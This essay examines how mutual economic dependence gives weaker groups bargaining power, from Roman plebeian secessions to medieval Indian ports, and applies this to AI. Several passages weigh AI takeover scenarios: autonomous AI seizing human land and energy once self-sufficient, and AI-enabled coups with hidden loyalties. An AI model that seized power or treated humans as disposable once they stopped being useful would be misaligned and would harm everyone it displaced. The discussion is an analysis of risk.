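# Mutual Economic Dependence in Power-Sharing Settlements, and Whether Superintelligent AI Would Need Humans

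## How being needed becomes bargaining power

A power-sharing settlement is a lasting arrangement in which groups that could fight each other divide offices, rights or income instead. Groups settle for many reasons, including exhaustion and fear, but one reason that recurs in very different societies is mutual dependence, where each side would lose something it values if the other withdrew. This dependence can give bargaining power even to a group with fewer weapons or votes, because the other side would lose by refusing it better terms.

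Groups contribute different things in different times and places. Owners of mines and farms need labor. Rulers with no other income need taxpayers. A port needs merchants who know overseas markets. A state with enemies needs soldiers, often from classes its rulers would prefer not to consult. A group has leverage because it can withhold its contribution, for example by striking, refusing to serve, refusing to pay taxes or emigrating.

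The same idea now influences debates about AI. If AI systems, or the companies that own them, keep needing human work, humans may keep getting decent terms. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds versions of this hope in the writings of economists, company heads and legal scholars, and argues that it fails once AI becomes capable enough. Judging that argument requires understanding how being needed helps someone get better terms, and most of what scholars know about that comes from older work on people and states.

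### Who needs whom

In the standard account, *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Emerson argued that power belongs to the relation between two parties. Someone who dominates one neighbor may defer to another, so Emerson objected to ranking people as more or less powerful, as if power were a trait like height.

Emerson argued that power comes from being needed. A depends on B to the extent that A wants something B controls, and depends less when there are other ways to get it, allowing for their drawbacks. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's rule is that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A, or Pab = Dba. The same holds in the other direction, so Pba = Dab. If A and B have equal power, neither might dominate, but two parties who need each other badly can still each get a great deal out of the other.

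Emerson illustrated the rule with two children who have no one else on their street to play with, so they take turns. Then a third child moves in and befriends the first but not the second. The second child is as good a playmate as before, but the first now has someone else to play with, and Emerson predicted that the first would gradually come to dominate. Economists would call the newcomer a substitute, something that replaces the other side's contribution. If the favorite game had needed three players, the newcomer would have been a complement, which makes the other side's contribution more valuable, and the second child would have benefited. Many arguments about new technology depend on whether it is a substitute or a complement.

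The terms a group can get depend on how hard it is to replace as well as how useful it is. Emerson asked whether a baseball team prizes its pitcher above its center fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and leaned towards scarcity. In Mohseni's bargaining model, if a buyer can get an input from any of several identical groups, competition leaves each group no better off than it would be without a deal, however badly the buyer needs the input.

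Emerson listed four remedies for the weaker party in such a relation. It can learn to want less of what the stronger party offers, or find other partners. It can give the stronger party honor and status to make it value the relation more. Or it can join with others in the same position, as workers do in a union, so that the stronger party has no other partners to choose from.

The economist Albert Hirschman reached a similar view of states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade benefits both partners, but stopping it rarely hurts them equally. Eichengreen (2026) explains Hirschman's "influence effect," in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Unequal dependence therefore favors the side that needs the trade less. Hirschman's cases included Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbors to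 the east and southeast. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) quotes a passage in which Hirschman held that even harmless trade between big and small countries creates the potential for such power, without anyone plotting to gain it.

### Putting numbers on it

Bargaining theory offers a way to work out who gets how much, which neither Emerson nor Hirschman does, but it relies on some strong assumptions. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people should each expect from a deal if they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and know each other's tastes. He started from what each would have without a deal, then set conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. The two should not settle on a deal if another would suit both of them better. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing options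 they would not have chosen should not change the outcome.

Only one outcome meets all of these conditions, namely the one that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. Where the parties can pay each other in money, the result is simple: each ends up with the same profit over having no deal. (A gain of 80 split into 40 and 40 gives a product of 1,600. Split into 50 and 30, it gives 1,500.)

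In an invented example, two groups, A and B, produce 100 a year together, and B alone would produce 0. They split the gains from cooperation equally. Suppose A could produce 20 alone. That 20 is A's outside option, meaning what it would have without B. Cooperation adds 80, and each side takes 40 of it, so A ends up with 60 and B with 40. If A then acquires machines or finds other workers, and could produce 80 alone, cooperation adds only 20 and the split becomes 90 and 10. Once A can produce the full 100 alone, A gets 100 and B gets 0.

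B may work as hard at the end as at the beginning, and the total is still 100. Only A's alternative has improved, as it did for the child with a new friend.

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models trade coercion between states and uses Nash's method to derive Hirschman's point. In the model, the country that would lose more in a trade crisis concedes half the difference between the two countries' losses. This gives the same answer as before in the invented example. If A and B had been sharing the 100 evenly, B would lose 50 from a break and A only 30. Half the difference is 10, so A's share rises from 50 to 60. The model also allows for a public norm against giving in to coercion, which reduces both the pressure on the threatened government and the size of its concession. Groups with a strong sense of honor or solidarity may well do better than the simple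 split implies.

The effect of A's 20 depends on whether A receives it while the talks continue or only by leaving them for good. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the term "outside option" only for the second. The more a party receives during the talks, the better its terms, but an outside option matters only if it beats the deal already on the table. Someone who expects to sell a house for £60,000 gains nothing from a rival offer of £59,000, because a threat to accept it would not be credible.

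The example assumes that A receives its solo output for as long as there is no deal. If A could collect it only by breaking with B forever, the split would be 50 and 50 in the first case and 80 and 20 in the second. B would do better until A's solo output reached 100, when B would get nothing under either assumption. Muthoo also points out that the more patient side gets more, and that poverty makes people impatient. A group with no savings would probably do worse than the equal split suggests.

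Wagner used bargaining theory to show that being less dependent does not necessarily give a state political influence, contrary to Hirschman's assumption. If A has already used its position to take 90 out of 100, it has no advantage left to use. To get B's political obedience as well, A would have to give back some income, and both would have to prefer that exchange to a bargain over income alone. How unequal their dependence is, and which side it favors, does not determine whether they do. In power-sharing settlements, the shares in the example should therefore stand for the whole package of money, offices and rights, since a group may accept low pay for secure rights, or the reverse.

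### When taking is better than trading

So far A can only trade or decline to trade. Nash made the same assumption in 1950, when he excluded any action by which one party could affect the other without its consent. He added threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). If the groups can fight, a further condition is needed, because A might prefer to seize B's wealth, worth G, at a fighting cost C, and do without B from then on.

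Seizure brings A the prize once and costs A the fighting once. It also ends B's cooperation, so every year afterwards A loses the difference between its share and what it makes alone. A yearly sum that goes on forever is worth that sum divided by the interest rate: 40 a year at 5% is worth 800, because 800 in the bank would pay 40 a year. The settlement therefore holds if

(A's share − what A makes alone) / interest rate + C ≥ G

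At 5% interest and with C at 0, peace holds if the prize is at most 800 in the first case, 200 in the second and 0 in the third.

| A alone produces | A's share | B's share | A's yearly loss from a break | Largest prize peace survives, C = 0 | Largest prize peace survives, C = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 800 | 950 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 350 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

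B's income falls by three quarters between the first row and the second, and so does the protection B gets from being useful. Under an equal split, and with B making nothing alone, B's income equals what A would lose from a break, so a group that becomes less useful becomes both poorer and less safe.

The interest rate also reflects how much A cares about the future. If it doubles to 10%, as it might for a ruler who expects to be out of office soon, the figures for C = 0 drop to 400, 100 and 0. The size of the prize depends on how easily A can seize B's wealth as well as on how rich B is. A house or a herd is easier to take than a merchant's standing with trading partners overseas, which is hard to transfer. Wealth that is hard to seize is one of the conditions for lasting tolerance between trading communities.

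The fighting cost does not depend on B being useful to anyone. In the last column, B has walls, allies or weapons that would make an attacker lose 150, and that loss is the same in the bottom row, where B's work has become worthless to A. Mohseni finds the same two components in human leverage over AI: the AI's dependence on what humans supply, and the losses humans can impose if bargaining fails. Once AI no longer needs humans, only the second component remains.

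That cost may also matter less as the AI becomes more capable, because Mohseni measures it against what the AI could produce, and the damage may stay fixed while that output grows. In the example, if A learns to get ten times as much out of a piece of land, the land B holds becomes worth ten times as much to A, while C stays at 150.

The zero in the table means that any prize would tempt A to attack. A may still not attack, since B may own nothing that A wants. Mohseni grants that an AI with no use for human resources could leave humans alone, but worries about AI with open-ended goals, because such an AI would always have some use for more land and energy.

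B can also buy peace by accepting a smaller share. Suppose A could produce 80 alone, the prize is 300 and fighting costs nothing. The usual split of 90 and 10 will not deter A. A split of 95 and 5 will, because A would then lose 15 a year from a break, which is worth 300, as much as the prize. So a threat can worsen B's terms without any fighting. Mohseni makes the general point that a bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if bargaining failed, which for the weaker side can be less than it had before the two met. In the bottom row, B has no income left to give up and could pay A off only with the wealth A might seize.

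The historical record gives little support to the idea that dependence keeps the peace by itself. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, examined pairs of states between 1870 and 1938, a data set with 270 militarized disputes and 14 wars. After controlling for shared borders, democracy, relative strength and alliances, Barbieri found that extensive economic ties made militarized disputes more likely and had no influence on whether wars occurred. Fourteen wars are too few to show much either way. Trade volume is also a rough measure of dependence, since a state that can buy the same goods elsewhere loses little if trade stops. Still, the result fits the inequality reasonably well, because lost cooperation is only one term in it and a large prize can outweigh that loss.

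### Two questions about AI

To apply any of this to AI, we have to decide who A is, and a few definitions help. Superintelligent AI is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Full automation means that machines can do every kind of productive work, whether or not they do all of it. The two may not arrive together, because a superintelligent system without good robots would still need someone to lay cables. Even under full automation, whether people would find paid work depends partly on comparative advantage. Whoever gives up the least of other goods by doing a task has the comparative advantage in it. Compute is the computing capacity that AI systems run on.

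People who ask whether AI will need humans are often asking two questions at once. One is whether the people who own AI will still need everyone else, and the other is whether AI systems acting for themselves will need any humans.

If A is the owners, B is the rest of the population, and AI is the substitute that raises what A can produce without B. This kind of conflict is older than AI. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI systems with physical bodies, warns that such systems will make employers less reliant on human labor and less responsive to workers' needs.

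Owners might want other people's savings as well as their labor. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) looks at who pays for the machines. Further automation may depend on money that people save out of their wages, even where machines already do much of the work. "Breakaway" comes when savings from the income of capital and artificial labor are enough to maintain the automated system and keep extending it. Production can be automatic before that point, so a population might lose its leverage as workers but keep some as savers. I suspect this leverage would be weak unless savers could act together, for the reason Mohseni gives about interchangeable suppliers.

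A can be the AI itself only if AI systems pursue goals of their own, and the owners are then in B's position along with everyone else. According to Mohseni, as long as AI remains a tool, A is whoever controls it, and the outcome depends on how much those people care about everyone else. Once AI systems act for themselves, it depends on whether they need humans to make chips, supply power and carry out repairs. Self-sufficient AI, which would have the machines and industry to maintain and copy itself with no humans alive, would put all of humanity in the bottom row of the table. Mohseni assumes that AI grows more independent of humans as it grows more capable, and does not derive this from the model. How far and how fast this happens depends on factories and power plants.

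The answers can differ, because owners might stop needing most people long before AI systems stop needing some. Mohseni computes a case in which a small group controls something the AI depends on. Until the AI is nearly independent, that group stays better off than it was before AI, even if the AI cares nothing for humans. Everyone else has to rely on the AI's care much earlier. A few thousand indispensable technicians would have bargaining power, but the rest of humanity would benefit only if the technicians used it on everyone's behalf.

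## Soldiers in early Rome and in modern mass armies

The best-known ancient story of people winning rights by withdrawing their service comes from Rome. In 494 BC the Roman Republic was about fifteen years old. A few noble families, the patricians, ran the Senate and each year supplied the two consuls who governed the city and led its armies. Everyone else was a plebeian, and Rome could not fight without them. Many plebeians were in debt, and creditors could imprison those who failed to pay.

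In the traditional account, a commander got these men to fight more wars by promising them relief, but the Senate refused it once they had won. The Senate kept the legions in the field, because soldiers under oath had to obey the consuls. Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (English translation 1912), writes that the soldiers first thought of killing the consuls to free themselves from the oath. When they learned that a crime would not cancel a religious duty, they marched to the Sacred Mount, a hill three miles from the city, made camp and waited.

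The city panicked, and people asked what would happen if a foreign war broke out in the meantime. The Senate sent Menenius Agrippa, a popular speaker of plebeian origin, who told the soldiers a fable. In it, the hands, mouth and teeth stopped feeding the belly because it did no work, and the whole body wasted away, since the belly had been nourishing them in return. The moral favored the patricians, but the plebeians came home with officers of their own, the tribunes of the plebs. A tribune could protect plebeians against the consuls, no patrician could hold the post, and anyone who harmed a tribune was cursed.

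Livy's terms contain nothing about debt, even though debt had caused the quarrel. The Senate had just broken a promise as soon as it no longer needed the army, and debt relief would have been another promise of the same kind, whereas tribunes would still be there after the next war. The tribunes also gave the plebeians a permanent organization, which is the last of Emerson's four remedies for a weaker party.

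The tradition includes two more notable withdrawals, or secessions. *Mobility and Secession in the Early Roman Republic* (Bradley, 2017) recounts that by 449 BC, a board of ten men appointed to write down Rome's laws had begun to rule as tyrants. Soldiers and civilians again left for the Sacred Mount, and the tribunate, which had lapsed under the board, was restored. In 287 BC the plebeians withdrew to the Janiculum, a hill just across the river. They returned when the Lex Hortensia, a law named after the dictator Hortensius, made the plebeian assembly's decisions binding on all Romans, including patricians.

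### Why the patricians could not replace them

The patricians had no army other than the plebeians. Their personal dependents could man the walls for a while but were too few for a season of campaigns. Rome had no coinage yet, so it could hardly hire foreigners in large numbers. The neighboring Volsci and Aequi attacked almost every year. Livy describes a night, dated to 460 BC, when some 2,500 exiles and slaves seized the citadel. The consuls were equally afraid to arm the plebeians and to leave them unarmed.

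The plebeians could also leave Rome. In Plutarch's *Life of Coriolanus* they say that any part of Italy would give them air, water and a burial place, and that Rome had given them nothing more except the privilege of dying in wars for the rich. Bradley calls a secession a "paused migration", a real threat to leave for good, though historians often describe it as a military strike. People moved between the towns of central Italy surprisingly easily. In 504 BC, according to tradition, a Sabine noble quarreled with his own people and brought about 5,000 followers to Rome, where he received land and high office. Rome could lose a clan in the same way. In a story set in 471 BC, the Volsci hoped that discontented plebeians would come over to them. A soldier who defects weakens his city's army and strengthens the enemy's.

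Bradley warns against treating speeches and reported motives in these stories as evidence for the fifth century, and the warning applies to nearly everything above. Macksoud, a classicist at Stanford, notes that only two substantial accounts of the first secession survive, one by Livy and one by the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus. Both wrote in Rome early in the reign of Augustus, more than 450 years after the event. Their accounts largely agree, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they worked in the same place at the same time. Even Rome's first historian, Fabius Pictor, wrote only in the late third century BC. *Authors, archaeology and arguments*, an introduction to the study of early Roman politics, finds nothing close to a consensus on how to use such texts.

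Koptev (2018), in *The Making of Plebeian Secessions in Roman Historiography*, is skeptical of the traditional story. Roman historians shaped it in the late Republic, when the ruin of small farmers by debt and constant war was a pressing issue, and Koptev thinks they projected that issue back onto earlier centuries. In their accounts, the same ruined veteran appeals to the crowd in the forum in 494, 385 and 326 BC. Rome finally reformed its debt law in the late fourth century, without a secession. Koptev suggests that the first secession was modeled on a yearly festival, at which new consuls led soldiers and crowds out to a mountain shrine, and that the crowd of 287 BC may have been colonists gathering to leave for new land. Meunier (2023), in *The Decemvirate and the Second Secession of the Plebs (451-449 BC)*, likewise treats the second secession as a historians' tale.

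Most modern historians accept the secession of 287 BC, which happened within a few generations of Fabius Pictor. Opinions of the two earlier secessions range from disbelief to cautious acceptance. Bradley accepts both, though not their details, partly because a mass walkout without bloodshed resembles nothing in the Greek stories that Roman writers might have copied. I find an argument he reports from the historian Kurt Raaflaub more persuasive. The tribunate was an extraordinary concession for an aristocracy to make, so the plebeians must have had some powerful way to force it. Whatever happened on the Sacred Mount, they most likely did so by refusing to fight.

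### When Rome hired professionals

If popular power rested on military service, it should have shrunk once Rome no longer needed ordinary citizens to fight. While Rome still needed them, the tribunes used that need as leverage, and in 151 and 138 BC they jailed the consuls in disputes over the draft. Then in 107 BC the general Marius began enrolling volunteers who owned no property. Soldiers served longer, often far from home, and looked to their commander for land when they retired. Sulla led such an army against Rome in 88 BC, and Caesar did the same in 49 BC. Augustus, who won the civil wars that followed, created a standing army of long-service professionals under his own command. In AD 14 his successor Tiberius moved elections from the popular assemblies to the Senate, and the people did little more than grumble. They could no longer gain leverage by refusing to serve, because the emperor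 was not asking most of them to.

The timing does not fit this account very well. Popular politics stayed lively for half a century after Marius, and in 58 BC a tribune's law gave the city's citizens free grain. Rome also kept drafting men throughout the civil wars, so professionals replaced the citizen levy only gradually. The fall of the Republic also has rival explanations. Conquest gave a few generals long commands and fortunes that the Senate could not control. The extension of citizenship to most of Italy after 90 BC gave the vote to many people who lived too far from Rome to use it. The Republic might also have survived if a handful of politicians had compromised in 50 BC. The change in the army could still have mattered under any of these explanations, since an ambitious general needed soldiers loyal to him. But it would have mattered because generals could use the new soldiers as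 a weapon, and the civilians' loss of leverage may have played only a minor part.

Professional soldiers kept plenty of leverage. When the legions on the Danube and the Rhine mutinied in AD 14, they demanded better pay and earlier discharge, and later emperors paid large sums for the loyalty of their guard. The mutineers did not demand the return of civilian elections. Rome still depended on soldiers, but they were now a separate group that bargained for its own interests, as indispensable technicians might in an economy run by AI.

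### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Modern states offer a second test with much better records. Many scholars think that mass warfare forced governments to treat ordinary people better. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes a paper by Alesina, Reich and Riboni, who argue that when states moved from mercenaries to conscripts in the late eighteenth century, elites had to win the population over by providing public goods, taking less for themselves and encouraging a shared national identity. A handful of countries introduced universal suffrage around the First World War, and the mass wars of the twentieth century coincided with steeper taxes on the rich and a sharp fall in their share of income.

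If mass armies had these effects, it matters why states wanted them and later stopped wanting them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, and concentrates on the 443 cases in which one of them was at war in a given year.

| Century | Average size of forces in a war year | Share of the population |
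|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Their explanation starts with food. Soldiers can march to a battlefield, but their supplies have to be carried, and for most of history armies lived off the land they crossed. Napoleon's troops moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. An army of millions became possible only when trains could bring its food and commanders could direct it by telegraph. To fill the ranks, governments then had to conscript the middle classes, who had long been able to buy their way out of service. Earlier states with enough money could hire foreigners instead of relying on their own subjects. Foreigners made up roughly half the soldiers of the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic, and more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several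 major battles.

To test this, Onorato and colleagues compared the size of each country's forces before and after three dates. After 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war, forces were larger on average by about two million men and by 2.1 percentage points of the population. After 1970, when cruise missiles became effective, they fell by about 1.2 million men and 2 percentage points. The French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars regard as the birth of the mass army, made no measurable difference to the size of forces across the great powers, a finding that remains in the version of the study published in 2014. France did raise about 730,000 men in 1794, but its forces exceeded five million in the First World War.

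Onorato and colleagues then measured the technologies directly. Every additional thousand kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more men in wartime, and once they accounted for track and missiles, the jump in army size after 1859 nearly vanished. The jump in the share of the population under arms fell only from 2.1 percentage points to 1.2, so something besides railways probably contributed to it. To address the possibility that governments built railways because they wanted big armies, they cite earlier research showing that states expecting war tended to take over their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not lay more track. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which had little use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917, the navy grew by a little over 150% and the army by 1,231%.

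The evidence that later weapons shrank armies is weaker. Great powers with cruise missiles had a smaller share of their people in the military, by 1.3 percentage points in the simplest comparison and about 3 in the fuller ones. But the pattern disappears without the two world wars, and great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Onorato and colleagues concede that France has not faced a war since then that would require millions of soldiers. Countries with cruise missiles also were not reliably less likely to use conscription. I think the railway result is well supported and the missile result is plausible.

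### What happened to the voters

Citizens' rights mostly did not weaken after the draft ended, which Onorato and colleagues date to 1960 in Britain and 1973 in the United States. If the missile result is right and governments extended those rights partly because they needed soldiers, the rights should have weakened. Britain lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after it stopped conscripting. The United States made the same change in 1971, when many Americans felt that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote, and kept it after the draft ended. Both countries now spend a larger share of national income on pensions, health and other social programs than in 1960.

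Economic equality has held up less well than the right to vote. In both countries, top tax rates have fallen far below their 1970s levels, and the rich take a larger share of income. We would expect this if the threat of mass war had been holding inequality down, but unions also declined and trade expanded in the same decades, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects.

So a smaller army does not necessarily mean weaker citizens. A right won through bargaining power can survive the loss of that power, at least for fifty years, because law and habit protect it. But these governments lost only one of their reasons to need the public. They still depended on people to work and pay taxes, and their smaller armies were still made up of citizens who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Neither country has had a government that did not need its people at all, so these cases don't show what would happen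 under one.

### Soldiers who do not refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this last check. Even the harshest dictators have needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and coups have collapsed when enough of them refused. AI systems able to do military and administrative work could replace both. A head of state might deploy systems loyal to no one else, someone might hide a loyalty in systems that others trust, or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. To restore the possibility of refusal, they propose building AI that will not help with an illegal seizure of power and letting several institutions inspect and use it.

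A state with precision weapons such as missiles needs fewer soldiers, but those who remain can still bargain, as the Roman legions could. A fully automated force would leave no soldiers to bargain. It would also reduce both of the protections that group B had in the earlier example. A would no longer need B's service, and it would lose fewer lives, and so perhaps less public support, if it attacked. Automated forces could therefore weaken the human position even while AI still needed human work elsewhere.

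A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would, however, depend on the machines. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. If the systems have goals of their own, they could take power for themselves, as generals who put emperors on the throne sometimes did. This risk gives a would-be dictator a reason to hesitate only if he doubts that the AI will obey, and it gives the rest of the population no bargaining power. But as long as people supply the fuel, parts and repairs that the machines need, they can refuse to continue. Mechanics and power-plant workers would then have the kind of bargaining power that the plebeian infantry once had, provided they could act together.

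## Trade between Hindus and Muslims in India's medieval ports

Rome's plebeians had weapons as well as useful skills, so it is hard to tell which protected them. The Muslim merchants who settled in India's medieval ports often had only their usefulness. On the Malabar coast in the southwest, Muslims made up less than a tenth of the population in the early sixteenth century, and the rulers and their troops were Hindu. Zayn-ud-din al-Malibari, a Muslim cleric writing in 1528, found it remarkable that these rulers left Muslims in peace and respected their customs, and he attributed this to the trade Muslims brought.

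Trade does not always have this effect. The Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in much of Europe were active traders, yet they suffered repeated attacks. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) tried to explain why the Indian ports were different and whether the difference lasted after the trade ended.

### Why Hindus needed Muslim merchants

During the Hajj, the yearly pilgrimage, Mecca hosted the largest textile market in the world. Only Muslims could enter the city, so a Hindu weaver who wanted to sell cloth there needed a Muslim merchant to take it. Pilgrimages to Cairo, Basra and Yemen supported smaller markets in the same way. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ports and Tolerance* (2021), Muslims on the African coast and the Malay peninsula had the same advantage, and it lasted close to a thousand years.

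Hindus could not take this advantage from Muslims by force, because it consisted of contacts, information and the right to enter a holy city. A mob that burned a merchant's warehouse would not gain his customers in Cairo. Even a large group of Hindu merchants could not have created a rival market on the scale of the Hajj, because buyers and sellers go where they can already find each other.

Inland trade was easier for Hindus to copy than trade across the Arabian Sea. A long journey by land could be split into short stages, and a Hindu merchant could take over one stage by buying goods in one town and selling them in the next. A ship crossing the sea had nowhere to hand over its cargo along the way. Hindu and Jain traders lived along the land routes as far away as Persia and Iraq.

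Muslim merchants also had to compete with each other. Most trading minorities admit only relatives or members of their own community, but any Muslim, even a recent convert, could follow the pilgrims and start trading. If the merchants in a port charged too much, newcomers could undercut them, so local Hindus kept more of the profit.

Local authorities valued such merchants. In 1026 Mahmud of Ghazni, a Muslim ruler from Afghanistan, sacked Somnath, a Hindu pilgrimage center on the coast of Gujarat in western India. Nationalist politicians still invoke the raid. Yet in 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to Nur-ud-din Firuz, a Muslim trader from Hormuz, so that he could settle in the neighboring port. The inscription recording the grant shows that the authorities expected taxes and prosperity in return.

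### Whom it pays to attack

*Trading for peace* (Jha, 2018) presents the reasoning as a formal model. A town contains locals and outsiders, who at first differ only in that outsiders have better prospects elsewhere. In each period, everyone decides whether to stay or leave, and those who stay decide whether to produce a good. Everyone then meets someone at random and can attack that person. The stronger side is more likely to win, and a successful attacker takes the victim's profit for that period, but both lose something from the violence. People who make the same good always reduce each other's profits, while people who make different goods may reduce or raise them.

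Jha looks for conditions that allow peace, meaning that nobody leaves, everybody produces and nobody attacks. Suppose the outsiders are weak and would rather leave than face repeated attacks, and robbing one would be profitable if the robber ignored the future. Jha proves that if people care enough about the future, peace is possible if and only if the two groups provide complementary goods or services. If even a single robbery would be unprofitable, peace is also possible between groups whose work does not affect each other, but still not between competitors.

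Suppose, for example, that a Hindu weaver has a 90% chance of winning a fight with a Muslim shipper and taking the shipper's profit for the year, which is 50. The fight would cost the weaver 15, so attacking would bring in 45 on average, or 30 after costs. But the shipper would then leave, and the weaver would earn 2 less every year from then on. At 5% interest, that loss is worth 40 today, which is more than the 30 gained. By the same inequality as in the earlier bargaining example, the weaver does better to leave the shipper alone.

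If the outsider is another weaver, driving him out would raise the local weaver's income. If it rises by 2 a year, the attack is worth 30 plus 40, or 70. If the local weaver is more patient, with an interest rate of 2%, the yearly 2 is worth 100, which gives the shipper more protection but puts the rival weaver in more danger. Competitors from the local group are safer because they have nowhere better to go and are harder to drive out. Jha gives this as one reason such violence tends to follow ethnic lines instead of class lines.

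In the same example, the shipper's advantage offers protection only if it is hard to copy and hard to seize. If locals could build up their own shipping within five years, the shipper's departure would cost the weaver at most 10, and the attack would be profitable. If the weaver could take over the shipper's business along with this year's profit, the weaver would also gain all the shipper's future earnings. Land, machines and simple skills therefore protect a minority poorly. Even advanced skills may not protect it forever. Spanish rulers relied on Jewish administrators, who were better educated than most Christians, until converts from Judaism could do the same work. Spain expelled its Jews in 1492. Jewish moneylenders in German towns also had to fear Christian competitors.

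The gains have to be shared because a rich minority is a tempting target. If only a handful of shippers served the port and each made 100 a year instead of 50, an attack would bring in 75 after costs, far more than the 40 the weaver would lose in future trade. A crisis also makes attacks more likely, since people in trouble care less about future trade. At 10% interest, the lost trade is worth only 20 to the weaver, and even a shipper making 50 a year is no longer safe. Jha suggests this may have happened in Uganda in 1972, when Idi Amin, facing an invasion, expelled close to 80,000 South Asians, badly damaging the country's economy.

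Minorities in that position often pay a ruler for protection, which can backfire. When a payment is small, the ruler may not know whether the minority had a bad year or is holding money back, and so may occasionally let a riot happen to show the minority what protection is worth.

All of this assumes that the shipper will leave after an attack. If the shipper had nowhere to go, the weaver could rob them again the next year. Muslim merchants could move their trade to another port, and ports competed to attract them. But being able to leave puts competitors at risk, because their rivals gain if an attack drives them away.

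People who cannot leave may still be able to withhold their work if nobody can force them to do it. Jha's main example is cochineal, a valuable red dye that indigenous people in Mexico made from an insect. Sudden changes in the weather killed the insects, so when a crop failed, Spanish officials could not tell bad luck from neglect. Spanish attempts to raise cochineal on plantations failed, and the Spanish left production to indigenous households, who kept some of the profit. In 1790, places that produced cochineal had populations 61% higher than similar places that did not. Humans dealing with a powerful AI would be more like the dye makers than the merchants, because they would have nowhere else to go. They might also lack the dye makers' protection if the AI could monitor their work closely.

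### Counting the riots

To test the theory, Jha searched travelers' accounts, gazetteers and economic histories for towns that had traded directly overseas before the eighteenth century without European involvement. Of these, 59 were still distinct towns in 1901, and Jha compared their records of Hindu-Muslim riots with those of other towns.

Between 1850 and 1950, about 10% of the medieval ports had at least one riot, compared with about 42% of other towns. The ports were poorer on average and had more mixed populations than similar towns, both of which usually go with more violence. Jha estimated that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as towns with similar locations and exposure to natural disasters, and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. The estimate for the number of riots ranged from less than a tenth as many to just under a third, depending on what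 else Jha took into account.

The averages imply only about eight riots in all 59 ports over a hundred years, so a few unreported ones would change the ratio considerably. Jha acknowledges that riots in obscure towns often went unreported, and that many medieval ports were obscure by then. The main tests therefore use only the 248 towns with complete data, which tend to be places where officials also recorded riots well.

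Merchants might also have picked towns that were already friendly. To account for this, Jha used sheltered inlets, which have no obvious connection with tolerance. Monsoon storms made these inlets very valuable to medieval ships, and 81% of the medieval ports probably had one nearby. If existing friendliness explained the result, towns that became ports because of their inlets should have been no more peaceful than other towns. Jha estimates that they were more peaceful, by roughly as much as the other medieval ports.

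The harbor evidence is weaker than it first appears. Jha ran six versions of the test on whether a town had any riot at all. All six suggested that medieval ports were less likely to have one, but only one result was statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. The evidence that ports had fewer riots was somewhat stronger. Before any adjustment, 17% of towns that had a natural harbor but never became medieval ports had a riot, which is not much more than the 10% for the ports themselves. The best support for the theory probably comes from its predictions about different kinds of towns.

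| Type of town | Relation between Hindus and Muslims | Riots, 1850–1950, relative to similar towns |
|---|---|---|
| Medieval overseas port | Hindus needed Muslim shipping | About a fifth as many |
| Medieval port blocked by silt by 1901 | The same, until the trade ended | Fewer, by about as much as in other medieval ports |
| Overseas port in 1907 | Muslims had lost their advantage | No clear difference |
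| Town on a medieval inland route | Hindus could run the route themselves | About 1.4 times as many |
| Town with a Mughal mint | Both groups competed for rulers' favor | About twice as many |

The Mughals, the Muslim dynasty that ruled much of India from the sixteenth century, had mints in towns that were rich and politically important. When Jha compares towns within the same province, the higher figures for inland and mint towns shrink and become uncertain, but the low figure for medieval ports does not.

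### How tolerance outlasted the trade

The first Portuguese ships reached India in 1498, and the Portuguese soon blockaded several important ports. The Dutch and English followed. By the early eighteenth century Muslims no longer dominated trade across the Indian Ocean, and many of the old ports had lost their commercial importance. If Hindus had tolerated Muslims only for their shipping, the ports should have been no more peaceful than other towns by 1850.

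Continued shipping cannot explain why the medieval ports were more peaceful. Silt from monsoon rains had closed 13 of them to ships, and these were about as peaceful as the others. The difference also outlasted British rule. *Breaking through the ethnic growth trap* (Jha 2025) reports that when British India was divided into India and Pakistan in 1947, there was significantly less ethnic cleansing in districts with medieval ports. From 1950 to 1995, the medieval ports had somewhat less than half as many riots as similar towns, though most of the medieval ports in the sample had had at least one riot by 1995.

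Jha's explanation is that Hindus and Muslims in the ports had built institutions, which Jha defines as organizations and customs that support one another. Famine, war or a new trade route could have ended the peace at any time, so both groups had reason to prepare for trouble. Once these institutions existed, no single person could easily undo them.

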